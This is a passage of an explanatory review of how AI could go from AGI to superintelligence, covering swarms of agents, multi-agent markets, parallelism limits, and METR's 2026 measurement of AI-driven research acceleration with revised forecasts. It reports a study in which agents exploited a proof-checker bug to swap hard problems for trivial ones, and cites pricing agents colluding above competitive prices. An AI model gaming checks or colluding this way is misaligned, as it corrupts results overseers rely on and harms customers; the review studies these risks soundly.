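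Genewein and colleagues reply that even if each model stalled near the human level, large, fast groups of them could still go far beyond it. This is hard to reconcile with their own definition of ASI, which requires outperforming large groups of experts at virtually every task. Experts sometimes invent new concepts, and if no single copy of a model can do that, it is unclear how a million copies could. The copies might still be superhuman at all work that needs only existing concepts, which includes most engineering.

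### Judging work that people can't judge

An AI that improves itself needs a way to tell whether each change is an improvement. People can judge this as long as they understand the work better than the AI does. After that, they are too slow and too often wrong, and an automatic test may contain errors that the AI learns to exploit. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and think it may be one of the most serious practical barriers to recursive improvement.

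Their example is a 2026 case study by Paglieri and colleagues, in which a group of AI agents tried to prove harder and harder mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. When the agents got stuck, one of them found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the others. Paglieri and colleagues think that power could have contained the cheating. An improvement loop that rewarded the agents' scores would have favoured the ones that cheated.

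Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, calculate how far an imperfect checker can mislead. If scores run from −1 to 1, the gap between the average score the checker reports and the true average is at most:

√(2ε)

Here ε is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much the checker's reported outcomes differ from the real ones. An ε of 0.02 allows a gap of up to 0.2. A better checker lowers this limit, but more training against the same checker doesn't.

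Developers could have AI systems write tests for one another or compete in games, where the stronger player tends to win however strong both are, but winning games doesn't prove general ability. Developers could also judge a system by its contribution to science, which is a much broader test but gives results infrequently. The difficulty of measuring ability would hinder recursive improvement most, because each cycle builds on the last evaluation. It would also hinder scaling, since so much training now relies on automatic scoring. It would least affect copies doing work that people can already check.

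### Deliberate slowdown

A serious accident, military misuse or public anger over lost jobs could lead governments or companies to slow AI down. Which routes this blocked would depend on the rule. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. A law that instead capped training at such a threshold would stop scaling, but companies could still look for better algorithms and run more copies of existing models. Restricting automated AI research would target recursive improvement directly, though inspectors would find such research harder to detect than a giant training run. Only very broad restrictions would block all four routes.

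Genewein and colleagues doubt that countries will coordinate well enough for a slowdown, because each fears falling behind economically or militarily. A slowdown would also delay benefits such as new medicines. They assume throughout that developers will solve AI safety well enough to continue, but admit that this is far from certain. If that assumption is wrong, companies may be unable to trust AI with research, which would slow recursive improvement even without a law requiring it.

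### Is the real shortage reliable contact with the world?

Ding and Wang think this list of obstacles misses what several of them have in common, which is that AI lacks "grounding", a supply of facts about the real world that somebody can check independently. They argue that AI is running out of outside confirmation that text is true and can't generate that confirmation itself. A new concept likewise needs evidence that it matches something real, and more computing power provides neither the confirmation nor the evidence.

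They add that most websites and business systems suit people better than they suit AI agents. Search results change from one visit to the next and stock figures go out of date, which a person barely notices. An agent may have to find suppliers, compare them, ask about changes, negotiate, pay and check the delivery. If each of these six steps succeeds with probability δ, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds with probability δ⁶, which is 53% when δ is 0.9 and 26% when δ is 0.8.

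Success becomes much more likely if the agent can notice a failure and try again. With two attempts at each step and δ at 0.9, the six-step task succeeds 94% of the time. A hundred-step task would almost never succeed with one attempt per step, but with three it succeeds about 90% of the time. Ding and Wang answer that time and cost limit the number of attempts. That is true of a payment or a manufactured part, but much less so of a computer program. METR's time horizons for coding have kept doubling every few months, so unreliable surroundings have not stopped agents from completing longer coding tasks.

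As a remedy, Ding and Wang suggest training and running agents in commercial supply networks, where a payment clears or a part meets its specification. They expect this to work better than simulation, which can only produce situations its designers allowed for. They also propose experiments that could prove them wrong. They work at Alibaba, which runs such networks, and they acknowledge that their case is strongest for sourcing goods.

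Commerce gives good feedback on whether an agent can run a business, but it helps little with designing a better learning algorithm, which researchers can test on their own chips. A lack of grounding in real-world feedback would therefore delay the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher less than it would delay the next step, from excelling at AI research to excelling at nearly everything.

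## 2025 and 2026: superintelligence from many cooperating systems

An AI that excels at AI research might still need years to become good at everything else. A group can fill its gaps faster by adding members that already have the missing skills. Hanson's economy of trading systems, Bostrom's collective superintelligence and Drexler's services all relied on this idea, and companies have recently begun to test it with large groups of AI agents, or swarms. *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (Davenport, 2026) reports that OpenAI set about 10,000 agents to work on a single problem in 2026, which led to its proof about the equations of fluid flow.

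If superintelligence comes from many cooperating systems, the group will be superintelligent, but no single member needs to be. Versions of this idea differ in how capable the members are and who coordinates them.

### Four kinds of group

The most modest version of this route starts without any AGI. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that general intelligence may first appear in a network of specialists, none of which is general on its own. They call this a patchwork AGI. In their example, an agent that has to write a financial report delegates most of the work to three specialists. One searches for company filings and market news, another extracts revenue and income figures, and a third writes code to analyse the trends. The first agent then combines the results into a report that none of the four could have produced alone.

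Tomašev and colleagues expect this mainly because of cost. The best general model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper ones that are good enough. Shared communication protocols let agents from different developers find and hire one another. A group of agents could also hire people for narrow or physical jobs. Tomašev and colleagues would still call the group a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the AI agents set the objectives and coordinated the work. Without that condition, almost any company whose staff use AI would qualify.

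Genewein and colleagues start later, with members that are already AGIs, and describe several ways to organise them. One is a company with no human staff. It divides a problem into parts and gives each part to the agent with the best skills or tools for it, so it can handle problems too large for any one agent's memory. Such a company might be a "group agent" with goals and beliefs of its own, much as a committee can adopt a plan that was nobody's first choice.

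A market allocates work through prices, so nobody has to assign it or know who is good at what. An agent that can do a job cheaply offers a low price and wins the contract. When a skill is scarce, its price rises, which gives other agents a reason to acquire it.

A fourth kind of group consists of copies of one model under central direction. Human organisations struggle to centralise because a manager can talk to only a few people. If each manager supervises ten others, a company with 100,000 front-line workers needs five levels of management, and information gets lost at every level. An AGI chief executive could exchange messages directly with 100,000 agents. Copies may also share a goal, which would remove much of the need for contracts and incentives.

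Human groups outperform individuals partly because their members work in parallel and partly because they know different things. Copies of one model can work in parallel, but Genewein and colleagues leave open whether giving the copies different instructions makes them different enough to gain much from diversity.

### Growth through specialisation

Specialisation could let a group of agents grow without more chips. Specialists do the same work with less computing power, so the group can use what it saves to run more agents, and a larger group has room for narrower specialists. Genewein and colleagues count this as a form of recursive self-improvement, which they call cooperative.

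Suppose specialisation cuts the computing power needed for each job by 20%. The same chips can then do 1.25 times as much work. If each round of specialisation saves another 20%, output after ten rounds is 9.3 times the original. But if each round saves only half as much as the one before, output never exceeds about 1.54 times the original. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion also depends on whether the gains shrink from one round to the next.

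People have gained enormously from specialisation. Genewein and colleagues point out that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to farm or hunt for his food, even with every relevant book to hand. AI's need for specialisation is less obvious. People specialise largely because learning a field takes years, whereas a general model already knows something about most fields, and every copy of it has the same knowledge.

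In today's groups, the specialists are often copies of one general model with different instructions, so the gains often come from working in parallel. Specialisation would save more if small models, each trained for one job, could replace the large general ones.

### A market of limited agents

Qi, Su and colleagues built a small working market, which they describe in *Economy of Minds* (2026). All the agents in a given market run on the same language model, but each has its own instructions and some limitation. An agent may have access to only one tool, for example, or may write only short answers. The market works like this:

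1. Each agent checks whether the current situation is one it should handle. If so, it can bid.
2. The highest bidder acts, and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it.
3. If the action earns a reward, the agent that took it keeps the reward.

Suppose one agent bids 2 and finds a useful company filing. A second agent bids 5, uses the filing to answer the question and earns a reward of 10, for a profit of 5. Its bid goes to the first agent, which makes a profit of 3 even though it never answered the question. Agents therefore profit from setting others up to succeed, and nobody has to work out how much each one contributed.

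Agents also pay rent, and new agents with corrected instructions replace those that run out of money. The richest agents produce slightly altered copies of themselves. A newcomer's first bid is always just above its rivals' bids, so every newcomer gets to act at least once.

Qi and colleagues tried the market on five tasks:

| Task | Market of limited agents | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 43.9% on average, 57.0% in the best run | 51.9% for one unrestricted agent |
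| Financial research | 52.5% on average, 65.0% in the best run | 45.0% for one unrestricted agent |
| Scientific research | 8.5% on average, 20.0% in the best run | 1.8% on average, 5.0% in the best run, for a self-improving rival |
| Running a neural network on a chip (energy × delay, lower is better) | 39.3 | 43.1 for one unrestricted agent |
| Moving data between data centres (cost, lower is better) | 673 on average, 657 in the best run | 930 for a coding agent that evolves its programs |

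The mathematics result is weaker than it appears. Qi and colleagues emphasise the 57.0%, but the average run did worse than one unrestricted agent. The market was also run on training problems first, while the figure for the unrestricted agent is the model's published score. The other four comparisons favour the market, some by a lot.

The bidding seems to have mattered less than the turnover of agents. In financial research, the average fell from 52.5% to 48.0% without auctions, to 33.5% when successful agents could no longer produce altered copies, and to 26.0% when corrected agents could no longer replace bankrupt ones. On the data-transfer task, running many agents without any such selection gave a best cost of 999, worse than the single evolving coding agent. Much of the benefit therefore came from improving the agents' instructions, which a developer might also do without a market.

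The experiment by Qi and colleagues supports the patchwork idea that limited agents can do better together than one unrestricted agent. But it provides little evidence about a group of a million agents, because they did not vary the number of agents.

### Do more agents help?

Using more agents can raise performance considerably, but it also takes more computing power. Epoch AI cites a test in which Anthropic's multi-agent research system beat a single agent, Claude Opus 4, by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal evaluation. The multi-agent system used 3.75 times as many tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model reads and writes, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of having several agents from the benefit of using more computing power.

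*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports a better-controlled comparison of 180 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising the agents, all on matched budgets. Extra agents helped on tasks that divide into separate parts, but could make performance much worse on tasks with many dependent steps and heavy tool use. A formula based on measures of coordination, such as how much work the agents duplicated, explained about half of the variation in results.

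Large software projects have given mixed results. A swarm of agents at the coding company Cursor built a web browser from scratch, but Lin writes in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that it "fell far short of polished software". The same early system also struggled to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its documentation alone.

In a September 2026 essay, *Swarm Scaling*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated how quickly the returns diminish. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, Ord found that a swarm of four agents needed about twice as many total tokens as one agent to reach the same performance. Each of the four therefore used about half as many tokens as the single agent, and because they worked in parallel, the swarm could finish in about half the time for about twice the price.

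More generally, Ord estimates that ten times as many agents are worth only three to five times as many tokens from one agent. This loss is the same λ as in the growth equation for AI research, where it measures how well researchers work in parallel:

10^λ = 3 to 5, so λ = 0.48 to 0.70

The shortfall increases with the size of the group. A thousand times as many agents would be worth one agent doing between 27 and 125 times as much work, and a million times as many would be worth one doing between about 700 and 16,000 times as much.

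In the growth equation, progress on fixed chips speeds up only if λ is larger than β, the rate at which research gets harder. Ord had hoped for a lower λ, which would have made an intelligence explosion less likely. An explosion is still possible if λ is in his range of about 0.5 to 0.7, but β would have to be smaller than λ.

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) argues that extra agents add much more speed than intelligence. They can finish many tasks sooner, but on the data so far, the gains from using them on harder problems shrink extremely fast and may stop altogether. He therefore thinks models of an intelligence explosion assume far too much benefit from parallel agents.

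If one agent has a 1% chance of solving a problem, there is a 63% chance that at least one of a hundred independent agents will solve it. If one agent's chance is one in a million, a hundred agents have a chance of about one in ten thousand, and it takes a million agents to get back to 63%. But copies of one model share the same blind spots, so a million attempts may be no better than one. The group also needs a way to recognise the right answer when one of them finds it, which is easy for a computer-checked proof and hard for a business plan.

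Agents that build on each other's partial results should do better than this. OpenAI's fluid-flow proof shows that a swarm of 10,000 agents can solve a famous problem, but it doesn't show how many of them were necessary. Naam says he would like more experimental data, and that his conclusion could change if agents learn to divide problems better.

Models do seem to be learning to coordinate. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) says he had expected people to spend years working out how to organise groups of agents, as they have with companies, but now thinks he was wrong because models have learned to do it themselves. If he is right, λ may rise with each generation of models, and estimates from 2026 may understate what later groups can do.

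### Steps that have to wait

Part of almost any project can't start until another part has finished. If this sequential part makes up a share s of the work, and N agents divide the rest perfectly, then:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Under Amdahl's law, the work that must be done sequentially limits how much additional agents can speed up a project. Suppose a project would take one agent 100 days, including ten days of sequential work. Ten agents can finish the other 90 days of work in nine, so the project takes 19 days, a speed-up of 5.3 times. A hundred agents need 10.9 days, and no number of agents can finish in less than ten.

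| Sequential share | 10 agents | 100 agents | 10,000 agents | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 times as fast | 50 | 99 | 100 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.99 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |

Real projects have a more complicated structure. Chai (2026), in *Predictable Swarm Scaling*, simulates a task as a network of steps, each of which can start only when the steps it depends on are complete. An extra agent helps only if a step is ready for it, and the longest chain of dependent steps sets the minimum time. Chai scores each simulated run by the share of steps finished and by the value of the best step. A swarm may finish many more steps than one agent without finding a much better one.

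The work on the financial report described by Tomašev and colleagues is almost entirely sequential. Nobody can extract figures from a filing before someone finds it, or analyse the figures before someone extracts them. The four specialists would not finish one report sooner than a single agent with all their tools, but they could work on a hundred reports at once.

A limit on how much extra agents can speed up a task matters more as groups grow. If Ord's estimate held at any size, 10,000 agents would be worth between 81 and 625 times as much as one. But if a tenth of a task must be done sequentially, they would finish it less than ten times as fast as one agent. Ord's range may therefore fit a company with thousands of separate jobs better than a team with one hard problem.

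The ceiling is especially relevant to ASI as Genewein and colleagues define it. Tens of thousands of experts working on one problem for ten years have presumably already divided up the work, so much of that time may have gone to steps that had to wait for earlier ones. Adding more agents of the same speed would not shorten those steps.

Faster agents would. If every agent thinks 20 times as fast as a person, ten years of dependent thinking takes six months.

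### Would the systems cooperate?

So far the agents in these groups have mostly worked for one developer on one goal. Agents with different owners and goals may not work together as well. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that today's methods of building AI prepare it badly for a world of other agents. By "solipsistic" they mean that developers train the AI as if it were the only one acting. Their argument can be put in five steps:

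1. Developers train and test AI on things that don't react to it, such as existing text and fixed benchmarks.
2. Once the AI is in use, people, institutions and other AI systems change their behaviour in response.
3. The harder the AI exploits patterns from the past, the more reason others have to change, and the sooner those patterns disappear.
4. How well the AI does then depends on what everyone does together. Several stable outcomes are usually possible, and some are much worse than others.
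5. An AI trained as if alone has not learned to help society reach the better ones, so it is unlikely to cooperate.

One of their examples concerns AI systems that book restaurant tables. Suppose 100 people want to dine in a city with 150 free tables. One person's system starts holding two tables and cancelling one at the last minute, which gives that person a better choice. If every system does this, the first 75 people hold all 150 tables. The other 25 people get no table, and 75 tables stay empty. Each system has done what its owner asked, but restaurants now have a reason to overbook, which makes every booking less reliable.

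Reinforcement learning, a common way to train agents by reward, usually assumes that this can't happen. In its standard model, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in situation s leads to situation s′ stays the same whatever general strategy the agent follows. In the restaurant example, this probability changes with the strategy, because the effect of holding two tables depends on how many other systems have adopted the same strategy.

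Trivedi and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a superintelligence could predict how others will react. A powerful new system creates situations for which no data exist. People may respond to the prediction itself, as voters do when a poll puts one candidate far ahead. The number of possible combinations of responses also quickly becomes unmanageable. They add that people may refuse to accept a decision they had no part in, even if the prediction behind it was correct.

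These are good reasons to expect mistakes, but not to expect prediction to fail altogether. Companies often anticipate roughly how rivals will respond to a price cut, and adjust when they are wrong. An AI that keeps learning after its release could do the same, probably faster. The point about acceptance concerns what people ought to tolerate. A powerful enough system might impose its decisions anyway, so the point is a reason to worry about such a system but doesn't show that it would fail.

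Developers can also change the first step. AlphaZero trained against an opponent that improved as fast as it did, although in chess one player's gain is the other's loss. Trivedi and colleagues themselves propose testing AI among partners that adapt to it, and Epoch AI expects developers to train future agents to work together. The conclusion therefore applies only to superintelligence built in one particular way, and even in that case Trivedi and colleagues say only that cooperation is "unlikely".

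Trivedi and colleagues also use "cooperation" in a special sense, to mean the process by which a society reaches good stable outcomes and avoids bad ones, which can include competition. AI systems may work together very well without cooperating in this sense. The paper cites experiments in which pricing agents built on language models settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to, which benefited their owners at the customers' expense. A collective superintelligence could be extremely capable and still treat everyone outside it this way.

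Trivedi and colleagues argue that competition rewards cooperation only under certain conditions, such as repeated dealings with partners who can be identified and punished. They are replying to people who expect competition to solve the problem because customers will abandon systems that behave badly. A developer can retrain an AI or release it under another name, so its bad reputation may not follow it.

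Others would prefer one well-aligned system to an economy of many, because one system would be easier to oversee. Trivedi and colleagues answer that a single system would still have to act among people, companies and governments that adapt to it. That is true, but one system could be easier to oversee than a million.

A group also depends on its institutions. At the simulated mathematics conference of 2026, the agents that reported cheating had no power to stop it. A market like that of Qi and colleagues would not have helped by itself. It pays whoever earns the reward, so agents that fooled an automatic checker would become rich and multiply. The group needs someone who can inspect the work and withhold payment.

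People would find this hard to do alone. Davenport thinks a person can track perhaps ten agents at most, and wants governments to ban large swarms. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) argues that the safety of cooperating agents depends on the world they share as well as on how each model behaves. The same is true of their abilities, since a research group that can't stop cheating will fill its shared store of knowledge with false results that later work will build on.

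### Would one system pull ahead?

Even a group that cooperates well may not keep power spread among many systems. Qi and colleagues tested one small part of this question. They added a generalist agent, with access to every tool, to their financial research market, where every other agent had only one. The generalist multiplied briefly, then shrank back to a single copy, while each successful kind of specialist grew to between five and eight agents. The generalist's instructions had become long and vague, while the specialists' had become more precise.

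This is encouraging for people who hope for a balanced economy of AI systems, but the test was mild. The generalist ran on the same language model as the specialists, so it had more tools but no more intelligence. It also couldn't improve its model, buy chips or change the rules of the market, all of which a real leader could do.

Suppose two companies improve their AI separately, by the same growth law, and one starts 10% ahead. The table shows the follower's level when the leader reaches 1,000 times the follower's starting level.

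| Each doubling takes | Follower's level | The leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as long as the last | 999.9 | 0.01% |
| As long as the last | 909 | 10% |
| 0.93 times as long | 829 | 21% |
| Half as long | 11 | 92 times as capable |

If progress slows as research gets harder, the 10% lead almost disappears. If progress is exponential, the lead stays at 10%, and if it accelerates slightly, the lead only doubles. With the strong acceleration in Yudkowsky's 1996 series, the follower has barely started when the leader finishes. The returns to research, which determine how long the takeoff lasts, therefore also strongly affect whether one system wins.

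Copying can keep the companies closer together, as Hanson argued it would, but how much closer depends on how fast AI improves. If a rival can copy each improvement after six months, the leader stays about three times ahead when AI improves tenfold a year, and a million times ahead when it improves tenfold a month.

Power can be spread evenly among agents without being spread evenly among their owners. If a swarm consists of a million equally capable copies of one company's model, and they follow that company's instructions, the company holds the power. A patchwork of specialists from many developers would be more balanced because each owner could withdraw its own agents, although whoever controlled the program that assigns the work might gain a great deal of influence over all of them.

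### Comparison with a lopsided AI researcher

A group of well-rounded AGIs and a single type of AI that is superhuman only at AI research would reach superintelligence at different speeds. The group needs enough agents of sufficient quality and a way to coordinate them, but it does not need acceleration.

To meet the definition that Genewein and colleagues use, a group of agents must do in about a year what 20,000 experts do in ten, so it must work about ten times as fast. If each agent is as good and as fast as an expert, Ord's range implies that this would take 27 to 125 times as many agents as experts, or roughly 540,000 to 2.5 million. A company that starts with 100,000 copies and increases its effective compute tenfold a year would have enough in about nine to 17 months.

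This is closer to a minimum than a forecast. It extends Ord's estimate to groups much larger than his swarm of four, and it ignores sequential work. It also assumes expert-level members, and raising median-level AGIs to that standard could take longer than building the chips to run them. Faster agents would shorten the wait, because 20,000 expert-level agents running at ten times human speed could do everything except fixed-length experiments without any increase in numbers.

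The gap between AGI and superintelligence could also start earlier with a patchwork, which could reach AGI before any single model did, possibly without anyone noticing. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of systems that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general intelligence. They think a patchwork could reach AGI gradually, or suddenly if somebody introduces a much better program for assigning tasks.

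The timing also depends on how easily businesses can use agents. When electricity and computers spread, companies first spent heavily on reorganising, and productivity gains came later. If agents remain expensive to connect to existing businesses, a patchwork of agents could take many years to complete. Tomašev and colleagues think adoption could be very rapid if shared standards make connecting them almost free.

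Estimates for the lopsided researcher's route range from months to decades, and the researcher must also acquire the abilities it lacks. It could build specialists in law, medicine or management and delegate to them, in which case the second half of its route would rely on a patchwork of systems too. An AI company would also run many thousands of copies of its superhuman researcher, so how well agents work in parallel affects both routes.

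If research gets harder faster than AI can speed it up, the group is likely to reach superintelligence first, at a pace that depends on chip supply and how well the agents work together. Rivals would have time to copy one another, and power could stay fairly balanced. If research accelerates strongly, a lopsided researcher would probably get there before the group, and the company that owned it could be far ahead before anyone else had built a group to match it.

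## October to December 2026: measured acceleration and revised forecasts

Every estimate of takeoff depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, which outsiders mostly had to guess until late 2026. Then METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, got unusual access to Anthropic, and its staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very unsure of the figure and would not be surprised if it were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

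### What METR measured

The public part of the case relies mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from Epoch AI that combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary of the assessment, METR found that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's progress in that year would have taken about two years at the old rate.

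Other reasonable analyses of the same scores give values from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

Anthropic's unreleased models also affect the result. Adding the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could support the case for a single jump followed by the old rate of progress, but he thinks the internal models rule that out.

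METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors besides AI probably contributed in late 2025. The 80% figure is a judgment based on about fifteen interviews and a large amount of internal data, and most of METR's reasoning is secret. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster. METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

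Readers therefore have to trust METR more than they normally would. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no compensation beyond free use of Anthropic's models, and that one team member declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

The assessment covers well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely progress on them tracks progress on messier work. The assessment also found that models could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers saw "signs of life".

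### From twice the pace to 1.7 times

If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, its contribution is:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

Everything else contributes a factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15, and the two factors multiply to 2. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project's response to the assessment, uses 1.7.

The width of METR's range affects the estimate of AI's contribution more than rounding does. With the share still at 80%, an overall speed-up of 1.3 gives an AI contribution of about 1.2, and a speed-up of 3 gives 2.4. If the same share applied to the 1.4 speed-up for all developers, AI's contribution would be about 1.3. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, so a contribution of about 1.3 would hardly have been a surprise.

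Making progress 1.7 times as fast is much harder than making staff 1.7 times as productive. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). She starts from the full doubling:

1. Training compute is not growing any faster than before, so better algorithms have to supply all the extra growth in effective compute. Cotra estimates that they must be improving two to three times as fast as they used to.
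2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and chips for experiments. If the two count equally and the supply of chips follows its old path, research labour must rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. AI's help then has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace, so after several months it must be larger still. Her rough figure for today is ten times.

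Genewein and colleagues estimate that chips and spending together multiply effective compute by 3.75 a year, and that algorithms multiply it by 3. For overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast, algorithms must improve about 2.5 times as fast, which takes about 6.5 times as much research labour even before ideas get harder to find. If AI made researchers only 1.7 times as productive, algorithms would improve 1.3 times as fast and overall progress would speed up by just 14%.

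Cotra compares the tenfold speed-up to working in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would have to coordinate. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. That is surprisingly close to her estimate, though people are poor judges of how much faster a tool makes them.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. Anthropic said on 10 November that it had met the threshold, but based this on what it expects from future models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by mid-July.

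### A test of research taste

More coding alone would not advance research very far, because someone still has to choose the experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn measured this skill in *TasteVal* (2026) by giving Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude designed the experiments, a coding agent ran them, and Claude drew conclusions from the results. The coding agent was the same throughout, so better results could not be due to better code.

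Jaffe and Sherburn compared Opus 5.5 with the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. The model used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently. AI's efficiency on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025, so on that trend AI would have matched the best human attempts less than four months before Opus 5.5.

This is the best direct evidence so far on a quantity that the AI Futures Project had to infer from other fields. It is also progress toward meeting the test for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which requires taste equal to that of the company's best researcher. But the evidence covers only eight short tasks, while a chief scientist decides which of a hundred possible projects gets a year of the company's chips, and nobody finds out for months whether the decision was right. That difference may be why a model can beat experts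 at choosing experiments while METR still finds it unable to do the most important work alone.

### Google DeepMind's steady trend

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of the company's production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, 2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but DeepMind credited this to more computing power and organisational investment. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

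The two companies may really differ, but they also use different indexes, and a modest effect from AI can be hard to detect at a company whose computing power is growing quickly. DeepMind's result still shows that AI can write most of a company's code without noticeably speeding up its progress, which fits the view that coding is only one part of research.

In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's senior leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). His account is weaker evidence than a measurement, and it differs from the earlier analysis, possibly because AI's contribution had grown since October or because he was counting help that the analysis found too small to be significant.

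### The forecasters' model gets a surprise

On 10 November the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts for the second time in three months. In August, under even the fastest version of its model, Kokotajlo's, there was less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November. The forecasters also estimate that METR's figure puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, whereas in February they had found it behind schedule.

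A forecaster whose model gives 4% to what happens should doubt the model, the measurement or both. Lifland and colleagues mostly doubted the model. They could not settle what had gone wrong with it, so they set several simpler methods beside a filtered version of the original:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
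| Extend staff members' own reports of their speed-up exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each extra point of capability adds to AI's help | July or December 2027 |
| A toy model by Tom Davidson, assuming that a software explosion happens | Some time in 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only the simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November | February 2027 |

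The first three methods are cautious in that they leave out any further acceleration from automation. The second may also err in the other direction, because staff may overstate their speed-up.

The fourth method's two dates come from different assumptions about the past. The earlier date is based on the assumption that AI gave no meaningful help a year ago, so all of its contribution has appeared since. The later date is based on the staff's reports of how the help grew.

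The third method depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel cites Anthropic's figures showing that Claude led under 1% of the company's AI research work in February and more than 26% in August. A straight line through 1% and 26% reaches 100% in about February 2028. An S-shaped curve through the same two points passes 99% in about June 2027. The last few per cent could be the hardest work, in which case neither curve would be right.

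The filtered model gives the earliest date because it keeps only the simulations that reach a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. In these, the AI usually has research taste equal to a median researcher's by September and then improves quickly. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May, the predictions moved later. Filtering is a sensible way to use new evidence, but here it relies on rare simulations from a model that was just wrong by a large margin.

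These six methods are not independent, because most of them use METR's estimate or Anthropic's own data, and the METR report influenced the forecasters more than any other source. If AI's true contribution were 1.2, several of the dates would move later together.

All the forecasters expected SAR to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave between a 35% and a 65% chance that TED-AI, which matches top experts at nearly everything, would arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo had been the most bullish of them, giving SAR an even chance of arriving before 2029. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the chance of SAR arriving in 2027 somewhat below 50% and expresses concern that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the expected outcome.

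### From SAR to superintelligence

The new forecasts imply a short step from SAR to TED-AI. Suppose a forecaster gives SAR a 70% chance of arriving before 2028 and TED-AI a 50% chance. Then in five out of seven cases where SAR arrives before 2028, TED-AI follows it before 2028 too. The forecaster must expect the step to take months, at least when SAR comes early.

The step from TED-AI to ASI has no separate date, but in Davidson's toy model superintelligence arrives in about a year if there is a software explosion. Cotra also thinks a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

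METR's measurement is much weaker evidence about this later period than about the present one. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now strongly expects full automation of AI research to come sooner, because AI is already better at research than he had realised and is improving faster. He is only moderately more inclined to expect an intelligence explosion afterwards. That would require the feedback loop between better AI and more research to strengthen with a fixed stock of chips, and he examines this loop in three parts.

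The first is how much research labour better AI supplies. Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than he previously thought, because a moderate rise in capability has recently brought a large increase in labour.

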